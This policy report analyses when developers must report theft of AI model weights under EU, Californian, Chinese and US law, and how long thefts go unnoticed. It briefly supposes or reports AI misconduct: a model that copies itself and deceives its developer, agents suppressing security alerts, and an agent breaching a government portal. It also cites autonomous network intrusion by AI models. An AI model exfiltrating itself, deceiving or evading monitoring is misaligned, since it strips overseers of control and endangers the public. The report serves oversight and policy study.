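If the model copies itself, California may require a report before anyone is hurt. Suppose the security team finds on day 33 that the model also deceived the company in a way that meets every condition of the deception category. The California report would then be due on day 48, only ten days after the EU report. If the company also saw an imminent danger to life, it would have to warn a suitable authority by day 34.

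California's deadline could easily be later. If the team knew on day 33 that the weights had been stolen but found evidence of the model's deception only on day 60, the fifteen days would end on day 75. If there was no deception, the company would have to report the theft to California only if it led to an injury. The EU deadline would be day 38 in either case.

Suppose next that the team can prove on day 33 that a hacker reached the storage, but the logs that would show copying are missing. The EU date doesn't change, because the Code counts access to stored weights as exfiltration. In California access is also enough, but only if it results in an injury, and the missing logs would make that link harder to prove. If investigators found that the hospital's attackers used a model that behaves much like the company's, they would have to rule out that it had been trained on the answers of the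 company's model. Finding the company's weights on the attackers' server would prove the copying.

In China, the company would have no proof of a data leak on day 33, but it might still have to report because of the cost of investigating the intrusion. That cost is much the same whether or not the intruder took anything.

### Companies outside the Code or below the threshold

A company that has not signed the Code has no fixed deadline for reporting the theft. But the AI Office interprets the Act as covering exfiltration for every provider of a systemic-risk model, so the company may still have to report it. The European Commission concedes that its guidelines don't bind providers, but it will base its enforcement on them. A company that didn't report would be relying on a court to reject the Commission's interpretation.

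The five-day deadline could still serve as a benchmark. The Commission expects companies that haven't signed the Code to explain how their own measures meet the Act's requirements, for instance by analysing the gaps between those measures and the Code's. A company that reported on day 45 would probably have to explain why it needed a week longer than a signatory. It might also receive more requests for information, since the AI Office would know less about how the company worked.

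A non-signatory could have a better defence if the stolen model was on the EU market before 2 August 2025. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring such models into compliance, so it could argue in December 2026 that its duty to report had not yet started. Under the Commission's broad idea of a model's lifecycle, the same argument might cover newer versions built from the same training run.

If the model had been trained with only 5 × 10^25 operations, the company would have the same duty to report to the AI Office but no duty to report in California. California does encourage voluntary reports, but the section is oddly worded. As Counsel Stack reproduces it, it refers to critical safety incidents involving models that are not frontier models, even though such incidents by definition involve only frontier models. Cal OES would presumably accept a voluntary report anyway.

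### A Chinese victim

If the victim is a company in Hangzhou with a closed-weight model on servers there, the Chinese rules apply without an assumption about foreign data centres. The company would have until 14:00 on day 33 to report to the provincial CAC office, if its response costs count. A laboratory attached directly to a central state body would have until noon, and an operator of critical information infrastructure until 11:00. Incidents involving state secrets follow separate rules, according to China Law Library. Those rules could apply if the company had built the model for the military or a security agency.

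Costs of 7 million yuan are far below the threshold in the industry ministry's emergency plan, so the company would have to report to the ministry's local counterpart only if the loss reached that threshold or the theft threatened national security or the public.

A provider that offers a systemic-risk model in the EU has the same duties wherever it is based. The European Commission notes that a provider from outside the EU must first appoint a representative there. DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed the Code, so if either had the weights of such a model stolen, it would be in the same position as any other non-signatory.

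California law is less certain to apply. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, and the definition doesn't mention where that person is. Read literally, it covers the company in Hangzhou. If the company did no business in California, it could object that the state had no power over it, and Cal OES would have few practical ways to make it report.

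### Financial harm only

Finally, suppose the criminal group uses the stolen model on day 121 to rob a bank of $40 million, and nobody is hurt. California requires no report, because the loss is below its $1 billion threshold.

The EU report on the theft is due on day 38, as before. The bank's loss may also count as serious harm to property, which would require a second report by day 165. The company might dispute whether a loss of that size was serious for a large bank, but by then the AI Office would already know about the theft.

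In China, the bank's loss of about 285 million yuan could raise the incident's grade, because an incident becomes particularly major at 100 million yuan. Companies must report significant new information immediately, so the company would have to update the provincial office on day 150. If the office accepted the higher grade, it would have an hour to inform the national CAC. The company could object that the bank's loss was a consequence of the robbery and not a direct loss from the theft of the weights. If the bank was in China, it would also have to report the robbery, but it would probably not know that the robbers had used a stolen model.

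## Whether a developer would notice the theft

Every deadline in these examples depends on the company learning either that its weights have been stolen or that someone has used them to hurt a person. A developer would probably notice a careless thief, and would soon hear about one who published the weights. A foreign intelligence service or a patient insider could have a copy for months before the developer found out, if it ever did. Most of the evidence comes from break-ins at other kinds of companies, so it gives only a rough idea of how long a theft of weights would go unnoticed.

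### RAND's five security levels

People who assess how well AI developers protect their weights often use the five security levels (SLs) from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND. Each level describes the attackers that a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Who they might be |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, or experienced ones attacking at random |
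| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Individual professional hackers, or skilled groups with other priorities |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups that can run more than 100 such operations a year |
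| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A leading intelligence service that has made these particular weights a top priority |

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways of stealing weights. The experts mostly agreed about what amateurs and criminals can do but disagreed more about what states can do, so the top two security levels are less certain than the others. RAND offers the levels as guidance, not as a compliance standard.

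The levels measure how hard the weights are to steal, not how soon anyone would notice, but RAND also recommends better monitoring as the levels rise. At SL2 a developer logs every sensitive interaction with the weights and keeps track of copies across its network. At SL3 it also searches automatically for unusual activity, checks frequently whether someone has already broken in, and runs a programme against insider threats. At SL4 it protects the logs in hardware, which makes it harder for an intruder to erase the evidence. A developer at SL2 might therefore have a record of the theft that nobody has looked at. SL2 doesn't cover insider threats, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks at that level.

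*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the attackers at the top level as having expertise years ahead of the public state of the art. A developer could easily miss an attack that uses methods its security staff have never seen.

### Where leading developers stand

Thiergart (2025) estimated in a May talk, *Security*, that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that the most advanced might be starting on parts of SL4, and that some were much lower. She has a good view of the field because she co-leads an industry task force on SL5, but she presented this as her own estimate and said that nobody had stated it publicly. In 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the frontier companies at roughly SL3. Both assessments are consistent with slow improvement, though neither is an audit.

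The companies' own documents don't establish whether they would notice a theft. Google DeepMind's safety framework refers to security levels aligned with RAND's SL2, SL3 and SL4, but the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that the framework doesn't specify the measures behind those levels. The company explained that it expects the concrete measures to change substantially. That is a fair reason not to fix a list, but without those details outsiders can't judge whether the company would detect a theft.

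If leading developers' security is at about SL3, they could probably stop a criminal gang or a disgruntled engineer, but not a determined state. The EU's Code of Practice sets roughly the same level of protection, so a company could comply with it and still not know that it had a theft to report.

### How long intruders stay unnoticed

The best current figures on how long intrusions go undetected come from the *M-Trends 2026 Report* by Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins. The report covers Mandiant's investigations of targeted attacks during 2025, which took more than 500,000 hours and involved over 16 industries. The median dwell time, the number of days from the start of an intrusion to its detection, was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024.

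Mandiant also recorded how the victims first learned of the intrusion.

| Who first detected or revealed it | All investigations | Ransomware cases |
|---|---|---|
| The company itself | 52% | 41% |
| An outside party | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker | 14% | 44% |

Ransomware groups announce themselves because they want to be paid. Someone who steals weights to use the model quietly has no such reason, so the 14% of cases that attackers revealed are a poor guide to this kind of theft. Among the remaining cases, an outside party discovered the intrusion first about 40% of the time (34 of every 86). Intruders went undetected for a median of 25 days when an outsider told the company, compared with nine days when the company found them itself.

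Spies stay hidden much longer than criminals. In Mandiant's espionage cases, the median time before detection was 122 days. The median was the same for North Korean IT workers, who get jobs at foreign companies and use their access on behalf of the regime. The IT workers are probably the closest comparison in the sample to a disloyal engineer at an AI laboratory.

Some intrusions last so long that the evidence disappears. Those involving the stealthy BRICKSTORM malware lasted 393 days on average, but many companies keep their logs for only 90 days. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) says this leaves them unable to see how the intruder got in. If a developer with 90 days of logs found an intruder on day 393, its records would go back only to day 303. It could prove that someone had been in the storage, but its logs would not show whether the intruder had copied the weights on day 200. The missing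 logs would matter most in California, where the developer would have to link the access to an injury.

### How far the figures apply to AI developers

High-tech companies made up 17% of the victims in Mandiant's investigations, more than any other sector, according to Kutscher. But the sector includes many companies that have little in common with a frontier laboratory, and Mandiant does not report a separate figure for thefts of weights.

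Frontier weights take up terabytes, and RAND argues that their size makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. Few employees have a legitimate reason to move that much data out of a data centre, so a large transfer should stand out if someone is watching for it. Compression could make the file smaller and the transfer less conspicuous. Still, copying weights is much harder to hide than stealing the ideas behind a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that some of those ideas can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

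Dwell time also starts at the break-in rather than the copying. An intruder may need weeks to reach the weights, so the developer might notice the intruder soon after the copying, or even before it. In this respect, Mandiant's figures are too high as estimates of how long a thief would have the weights before anyone knew.

The kind of attacker matters more, however. Frontier weights would interest intelligence services and commercial spies, so 122 days is a more cautious assumption than 14. In the invented case in the previous section, the company received its first alert on day 30. If it had received the alert on day 122 and confirmed the theft at once, the criminals would already have attacked the hospital, on day 121. The EU report would have been due on day 127. A four-hour deadline for reporting to a Chinese provincial office would also have started too late to warn the hospital.

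There is a further problem with all of these figures, which is that a break-in nobody discovers has no dwell time. If a share *u* of intrusions never comes to light, the share that someone detects within the published median is:

(1 − *u*) / 2

If 40% of intrusions are never discovered, victims learn of only 30% within 14 days, rather than the half that the published median suggests. Nobody knows the real share of undiscovered intrusions, *u*, but it is probably higher for espionage than for ransomware, since a ransomware attack depends on the victim finding out.

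A model that copies itself would be a different kind of intruder, and incident-response statistics provide almost no information about it. Thiergart argues that developers should treat AI systems as a new type of insider threat. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts, so such an insider might also be able to interfere with monitoring.

### Leaks and intrusions on the public record

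RAND knew of at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had leaked irretrievably by 2024. It cited press reports about Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French developer Mistral.

Meta began giving LLaMA's weights to approved researchers in February 2023. About a week later, someone posted a copy on the internet forum 4chan. Anyone could download it, so people could notice the leak without a monitoring system. Whether Meta reported the leak to an authority is not publicly known, but two US senators wrote to the company about it in June.

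The Mistral leak came to light in much the same way. In January 2024 a model of unknown origin appeared on Hugging Face, and users noticed that it behaved like one of Mistral's. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked an older model. It is not publicly known when the employee copied the model or whether Mistral told an authority.

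In both cases the developer had already given the weights to someone else, so the leaker did not have to take them from the developer's storage. This explains how Bengio and colleagues could know of no confirmed theft of weights in December 2025 even though the two leaks were public. The leaks are still relevant because a developer that hands out copies can't monitor the recipients' computers and may learn of a theft only when the public does.

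In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's staff forum and took information about its technology but no weights. The company told its employees in April 2023 but did not tell the FBI. The public learned of the breach from the press in July 2024. It is unclear how long the hacker had been reading the forum before OpenAI noticed.

According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the outsiders who used Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 gained access on the day Anthropic launched its limited release. They apparently did not take the model's weights. It remains unclear who noticed first and whether Anthropic told an authority. The contractor's involvement suggests that a developer's own monitoring may not be enough if other companies have access to the model. In July 2026, Hugging Face detected the intrusion by OpenAI's models before OpenAI acknowledged it.

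The case of the former Google engineer is more informative about insiders. According to Thiergart, the engineer took more than 500 documents on chip design. US prosecutors dated the first copying to May 2022, but Google did not discover most of it until around the end of 2023, about 19 months later. Google said it then quickly referred the case to law enforcement, and the FBI searched his home in January 2024. Nearly all of the delay came before Google, a company with a strong reputation for security, noticed the theft, so a reporting deadline of any length would have made little difference to when the authorities found out. Weights would have been harder to take unnoticed than documents.

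### Why the known cases are a biased sample

A theft becomes public only if someone notices and discloses it. Whoever leaked LLaMA made the leak public by posting the file. An intelligence service that steals weights for its own use would try to keep the developer from noticing, and a developer that notices may prefer not to disclose the theft.

RAND gives good reasons to think that many attacks stay secret. It reports that most advanced, persistent intrusions go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed also said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The experts did not identify these attacks, so outsiders cannot check the claim, but they are the people most likely to know. RAND concludes that estimates based only on detected operations would systematically understate how often advanced attacks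 occur.

The lack of confirmed weight thefts is therefore weak evidence that none has happened. Suppose, for illustration, that developers notice half of all thefts and that 40% of those they notice become public. Each theft then has a 20% chance of becoming known. If there had been five thefts, the chance that none had become public would be 0.8^5, or about 33%. With twenty thefts it would be about 1%, so the lack of confirmed cases is better evidence against frequent theft than against a few successful operations by states.

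Weights are large and developers have good reason to guard them, so there may have been no thefts of the kind people fear. RAND's argument shows that the public record can't settle whether any have happened, but it isn't evidence that stolen frontier models are already in circulation.

The known cases are also biased toward fast discovery. A developer can discover a theft quickly when the leaker publishes the file within a week, but a thief who keeps the file private may leave traces only in the developer's own logs.

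### How cheap intrusion is becoming

RAND wrote its levels in 2024, when most attackers were still limited by the number of skilled people available. AI models are weakening that limit. On 1 December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help. The network, Zero Energy, had no deliberately planted way in. No model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April of that year, when Claude Mythos Preview did.

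The institute spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for the two models that succeeded:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
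| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a customer could do with the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The network represented an ordinary company, not a laboratory with special protection for its weights. The price covers only the use of the model, so a real attacker would have other costs, such as researching the target and storing the stolen data.

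An attacker would also need a model without safeguards. This could be an open-weight model, since users can remove its safeguards. In its Frontier AI Trends Report, the AI Security Institute found that open-weight models' lag behind the leading closed models in hacking ability had shrunk from the six to ten months it measured in 2025. The comparison covers progress up to February 2026, and the institute warns that it does not predict whether open models will match the larger jumps since then. An attacker could also use a stolen closed model to help steal another.

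Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-associated groups already use AI tools to assist real attacks. Mandiant also found that attackers were using AI to work faster, but it did not regard 2025 as the year in which AI directly caused breaches, because the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from basic human and organisational failures. Mandiant's data end before the models in the UK test existed, so its finding is compatible with the test's result.

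Low costs let an attacker try many times. If each attempt on a well-defended target had a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. At the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run, 100 attempts would cost $16,800, less than 2% of the €1 million budget that the EU's Code assumes for a capable group without state backing. Attempts against one company would not be fully independent, though, since a defence that stops the first may stop the rest, and each failure gives the security team another chance to notice the attack.

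The UK test had no security team, so it can't show how often one would notice an intruder. But an intruder that needs about 15 hours leaves much less time to react than one that needs several weeks. If it went undetected for the median dwell time in Mandiant's sample, it would have finished almost two weeks before anyone detected it.

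## Other legal duties through which a government might learn of a theft

A developer may have to report a theft of weights under laws that aren't about AI, such as those protecting investors, critical infrastructure or personal data. These laws fill only some of the gaps. The US securities rule covers listed companies, the EU's network security directive covers cloud providers, and most of the others would not cover a theft of weights alone. None requires the recipient of a report to pass it on to Cal OES or the AI Office.

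| Law | Does it cover a theft of weights alone? | Who would learn | First deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US securities rule | Yes, if a listed company considers it material | Investors and the public | 4 business days after that decision |
| US critical-infrastructure rule (not yet in force) | Probably, as proposed | Federal cybersecurity agency | 72 hours |
| California's data-breach law | Almost never | Affected residents, often the state Attorney General | 30 days |
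| EU network security directive (NIS2) | Yes for cloud providers, doubtful for others | National cybersecurity authority | 24 hours |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Rarely | National incident-response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours |
| GDPR | Only if the model contains personal data | Data protection authority | 72 hours |

### Disclosure to investors

A Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule adopted in July 2023 requires companies listed in the United States to disclose material cybersecurity incidents under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which companies use to announce important events between their regular reports. The rule covers unauthorised events that jeopardise the confidentiality of information on a company's systems, which includes the theft of weights. The company must file the form within four business days of determining that the incident is material, according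 to Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident*. It must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely impact on the company.

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have been listed for years. Anthropic joined them on 19 November 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The rule does not apply to OpenAI because it is private. Alibaba and Baidu trade in New York as foreign companies, which need to tell American investors about a material incident only if they disclose it, or must disclose it, elsewhere.

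An incident is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. There is no dollar threshold, and damage to a company's reputation or competitive position can count. The cost of developing a $500 million model is only about 0.03% of Anthropic's value on its first day of trading. But investors value the company partly because rivals can't run its models, so the theft of its best one would probably be material. The theft of a model it was about to retire might not be. Amazon or Microsoft, which earn most of their money in other ways, could more easily decide that a theft was immaterial.

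The four days start when the company decides that the theft is material, not when the theft happens or is discovered, but the company may not delay that decision unreasonably. In the invented case of the hospital attack, the company confirms the theft on day 33. If it decides on day 40, a Monday, that the theft is material, its filing is due on Friday, day 44. That is six days after its report to the AI Office and 77 days before the attack.

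The US Attorney General can postpone the filing if it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first postponement lasts up to 30 days, and a second can add up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances, a third can add up to 60 days on national security grounds. Investors might then learn of the theft only on day 164, after the attack on the hospital. But a company has to request a postponement through the FBI, so federal investigators would know about the theft long before the public did.

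Cal OES and the AI Office would have to find the filing themselves. They might learn little from it, since the company can leave out technical details whose disclosure would hamper its response, and could probably describe the theft without naming the model. Companies also increasingly disclose non-material incidents under a different heading, Item 8.01, according to Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends*, but these disclosures are voluntary.

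Item 1.05 may be rescinded. LexBlog describes continuing efforts to repeal the cybersecurity disclosure rules, whose future became less certain after Paul Atkins became SEC chair in April 2025. Trade groups repeated the request in SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), arguing that Item 8.01 and companies' periodic reports are adequate for material incidents. Under that approach, a theft of weights could go undisclosed for months, until the company's next quarterly report. The company still couldn't safely describe theft in that report as a mere possibility once it had happened. In 2021 the publisher Pearson paid $1 million to settle SEC charges that it had described a data breach as hypothetical after it had occurred.

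### The federal rule for critical infrastructure

Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), a 2022 federal law, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) could eventually learn of many thefts. Companies don't have to comply until CISA issues a final rule, which was due in October 2025. CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule was still pending on 10 November and that only federal civilian agencies currently have to report incidents to CISA. The review can take up to 90 days, according to *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026), so it could last until 30 December.

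The rule's final text is not public, according to Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026), so the April 2024 proposal is the best guide to what it will require. The proposal doesn't single out frontier developers, but it would very probably cover them. It applies to every company in 16 sectors, including information technology, that exceeds the size limit for a small business. For software publishers that limit is $47 million in revenue, according to Venable's *CIRCIA* (2024), and the leading AI developers earn billions.

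Many participants at CISA's public meetings in June 2026 wanted to abolish the size test. If CISA did so, a developer would be covered only if it met one of the narrower tests for its sector. These include providing IT services to the federal government and making certain software that controls access to other systems. A developer that sold its models to federal agencies would struggle to argue that neither test applied.

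The proposal covers theft much better than SB 53 does, and an incident could be reportable under it even if nobody was hurt. CISA (2024) explains that a "meaningful exfiltration of data" would typically be reportable as a substantial loss of confidentiality. An intruder's persistent access to a company's systems would typically be reportable too, which would help when the company can't tell from its logs whether the intruder copied anything. If the intruder got in by compromising a cloud provider, unauthorised access to non-public information would be reportable whether or not the loss was substantial.

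A company would have 72 hours to report from when it reasonably believed that a reportable incident had occurred. In the hospital example, the report would be due at 10:00 on day 36, two days before the EU report. Many companies asked CISA to start the period only when they had confirmed an incident. In this example, that change would matter only if the alert on day 30 had already given the company a reasonable belief.

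CISA could share the report with other federal agencies for cybersecurity purposes, or to respond to a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm. The FBI could therefore learn of the theft quickly. The public could not obtain the report under freedom-of-information law, and no agency could punish the company solely for submitting it. CISA could demand information from the company, and then issue a subpoena, only if it had reason to believe that the company had failed to report. It might have no such reason if the theft were secret.

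A separate federal rule now in preparation will give government contractors 72 hours to report breaches involving "controlled unclassified information", according to *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026). The term covers sensitive but unclassified government information. The weights of an ordinary commercial model would rarely qualify, but the weights of a model trained on an agency's restricted files might.

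### State data-breach laws

Every American state requires companies to notify people when someone steals certain personal data. California's law covers a person's name together with details such as a social security number, bank account or medical information. It also covers login details for online accounts. A file of weights contains none of these in a form that anyone could look up, and the developer would not know whom to notify about details the model had memorised.

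If the thief also takes customer records, the company must notify the affected Californians within 30 days of discovering the breach, a deadline that has applied since January 2026. If more than 500 Californians are affected, the company must also send a copy of the notice to the state Attorney General within 15 days of notifying them. In the example, the residents would hear by day 63 and the Attorney General by day 78. The notice would not have to mention the weights, but it would give the Attorney General, who also enforces SB 53, a reason to ask what else the thief had taken.

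### Three European laws

The NIS2 Directive, the EU's main network security law, applies mostly to medium-sized and large organisations in certain sectors. AI development is not one of them, but cloud computing is, so Google, Microsoft and Amazon are covered through their cloud businesses. Anthropic and OpenAI might be covered too, because they sell access to software that runs on remote servers. But the directive defines cloud computing as access to a "scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources", which describes rented servers better than a chatbot.

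A 2024 implementing regulation defines which incidents are significant enough that cloud providers must report them. An incident qualifies if it has led, or could lead, to the exfiltration of the provider's trade secrets. Closed weights are almost certainly a trade secret, because their secrecy makes them valuable and their owner works to protect it. A direct financial loss above €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower, also qualifies. No other general law in Europe or the United States fits a theft of weights so well.

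A provider must send an early warning to the national cybersecurity authority or incident-response team within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours of becoming aware, and a final report is normally due within a month of that notification. In the example, if the company counted as a cloud provider, it would have to warn the authority by day 34, four days before its deadline for reporting to the AI Office. This duty could matter most for a company that has not signed the Code of Practice. Such a company might dispute whether the AI Act requires a report and still have to warn a national authority within 24 hours.

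The Cyber Resilience Act, which deals with the security of digital products, fits weight theft less well. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to give a first warning within 24 hours of learning of a severe incident affecting a product's security or a vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. Copying a model's weights does not alone make the app on a customer's phone less secure. Tampering with the weights might, if the altered model then leaked the customer's data or wrote malicious code. A report under the Act could also reveal part of a theft if the thief got in through a flaw in another company's software, because that company would have to report the flaw once it knew attackers were exploiting it. The report would go to a national incident-response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but might not identify what the thief had stolen.

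Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company has 72 hours to notify a data protection authority of a breach of personal data, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. This duty applies to stolen weights only if the model itself contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. Whether it is depends partly on how likely it is that someone could extract the data. A thief with the weights can keep trying indefinitely, which strengthens the case for notification. But a developer that reported the theft on this ground would be admitting that its model contains personal data, which would affect whether and how it may use the model, so most developers would probably prefer to argue that the model contains none.

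### Merging the European reporting channels

A company could have to report a single intrusion under all three of these laws as well as the AI Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law under which companies would report once, through a single portal run by ENISA, which would forward each report to the right authorities. The portal would cover NIS2, the GDPR, the Cyber Resilience Act and three other sets of rules, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting*. The proposal would mainly simplify how companies file reports. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* notes that the NIS2 triggers and deadlines would stay as they are.

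AI incident reports are "not yet included" in the portal, according to Telefónica's *Regulatory Simplification*. DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026) recommends that the portal cover the AI Act too. If it did, the AI Office and a national cybersecurity authority could receive a theft report at the same time, provided that the theft was reportable to both.

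The single EU portal is in doubt because the Council, which represents the member states, prefers a separate entry point in each country. It agreed this position on 21 October 2026, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Negotiations can start only when Parliament has agreed its own position. The Commission also wants to give companies 96 hours to report a breach under the GDPR, and to require a report only where the risk to people is high. Data protection authorities would then be even less likely to hear about stolen weights.

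### Telling the police, government agencies or rivals

A developer can always report a theft voluntarily. The FBI is the obvious choice in the United States, and Google's referral of its former engineer shows that a company may report quickly when it wants a prosecution. CISA also takes voluntary reports. Its revised reporting form, introduced in November 2026, includes a question about whether an insider was involved, and Mascellino notes that a federal programme can protect voluntary reports from disclosure. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said the purpose is to use what one organization detects to protect others.

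Government AI institutes could tell the rest of the government what a stolen model can do, which police forces and cybersecurity agencies mostly don't know. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute both test frontier models in cooperation with their developers. If one of them had recently tested the stolen model, it could quickly advise whether the model would be a serious cyberweapon or was no more dangerous than an average chatbot. But these institutes are research partners rather than regulators, and developers have no general legal duty to tell them about a theft.

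Developers can also warn each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Such warnings could stop a thief from using the same method on a second laboratory. But a company might well describe the method without admitting that it had lost its weights, and the Forum is not a channel to any government. American companies that share information about cyber threats with the government and with competitors rely on a 2015 law that protects them from some legal liability. Geller (2026) reports in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* that associations of infrastructure operators asked Congress in November 2026 to renew the law for ten years.

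The developer decides whether and when the government learns of a theft through any of these routes. It could call the FBI within an hour of discovering the theft, or never tell anyone outside the company.

### Employees who report a theft

If the company does not report a theft, an employee may be the only person who can tell an authority. SB 53 protects some employees from retaliation, but its protection is poorly suited to a theft that causes no injury. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of the safety team would normally qualify, but an engineer who happened to notice strange traffic from a storage server might not.

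The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe one of two things, the first of which is that the developer has violated SB 53. A large developer violates it by breaking a published promise about security or making a materially false statement about its safeguards, so the law would protect an employee who reported either. Not disclosing a theft that has injured nobody is not a violation.

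Alternatively, the employee can believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. Leaving dangerous weights poorly protected would probably count as the developer's own activity, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes how a developer stores its models. The company could still reply that the danger comes from the thief's activities. The employee's case would be fairly strong for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon and weak for one with no unusual abilities.

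SB 53 protects disclosures to the state Attorney General, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to address the problem. Cal OES is not among these protected recipients, even though it runs the portal for incident reports. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and brief their officers and directors on those reports every quarter, but this ensures only that the company's leadership knows about them.

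California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, is probably more useful. It protects any employee who tells a government agency or the police about a suspected violation of the law, and stealing weights is a crime whether or not anyone gets hurt. In *McVeigh v. Recology San Francisco* (2013), a California appeal court held that the section also covers reports of unlawful acts by third parties such as contractors and fellow employees. An engineer who reported a colleague for stealing model weights would have a good claim to protection, and one who reported an outside hacker would have a reasonable one. Federal law also protects people who reveal trade secrets in confidence to an official to report a suspected crime.

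If a listed company hides a material theft from investors, an employee can also report it to the SEC. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects when these exceed $1 million, and the law forbids employers to retaliate against them. The SEC would investigate what the company told its shareholders, however, rather than look for the stolen model.

Employees in Europe can report directly to the EU's AI regulator, the AI Office, which opened a channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower rules have protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. An employee in California could also use the channel, but would have to rely on American law for protection against dismissal.

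## Whether theft should be reportable before anyone is hurt

The EU's Code of Practice requires its signatories to report a theft of weights whether or not it has hurt anyone. None of the three American states with frontier AI laws requires this. The argument for the European approach is good when the developer knows that a thief has copied a closed model more capable than any public one, but much weaker when it only suspects that someone accessed its storage.

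### The argument for early reporting

The argument rests on three premises:

- theft removes the safeguards that made the model acceptable to use;
- any harm is likely to come some time after the theft;
- an authority that knew about the theft could use that time to prevent or reduce the harm.

If any of them is false for a particular theft, an early report of it achieves little.

A stolen model immediately loses the developer's filters and account checks but keeps its trained refusals. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that a stolen model probably keeps some safeguards, but that someone who fully controls it "can train those away". That takes some skill and computing power, though far less than building the model did. The loss of safeguards matters less if the model is no better than those anyone can download, because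 the thief could have had an unguarded model anyway.

Nobody knows how long harm would take to follow, since there is no documented case to measure. A thief has to find suitable servers, get the model running, remove its refusals and plan something. An intelligence service with its own data centre might need days, and a criminal group might need months. If the developer discovers the theft on day *D*, has *r* days to report it, and the harm comes on day *H*, the authority has at least this many days to act:

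*H* − *D* − *r*

In the invented hospital case, that is 83 days (121 − 33 − 5) for the AI Office. If the criminals had attacked on day 40, it would have been two days. If the developer had not noticed the theft by then, no deadline, however short, would have helped. The second premise therefore holds only for thefts that the developer discovers in time, and skilled spies may well avoid discovery.

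Companies could give this notice voluntarily, but their record with other incidents is poor. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox.

### What an authority could do with notice

Warning other developers would probably be the most useful first step. If the thief got in through a shared contractor or a flaw in common software, the same route may be open at other laboratories. Police and intelligence agencies could also look for the stolen copy, for example by asking cloud companies about new customers who had rented servers large enough to run it.

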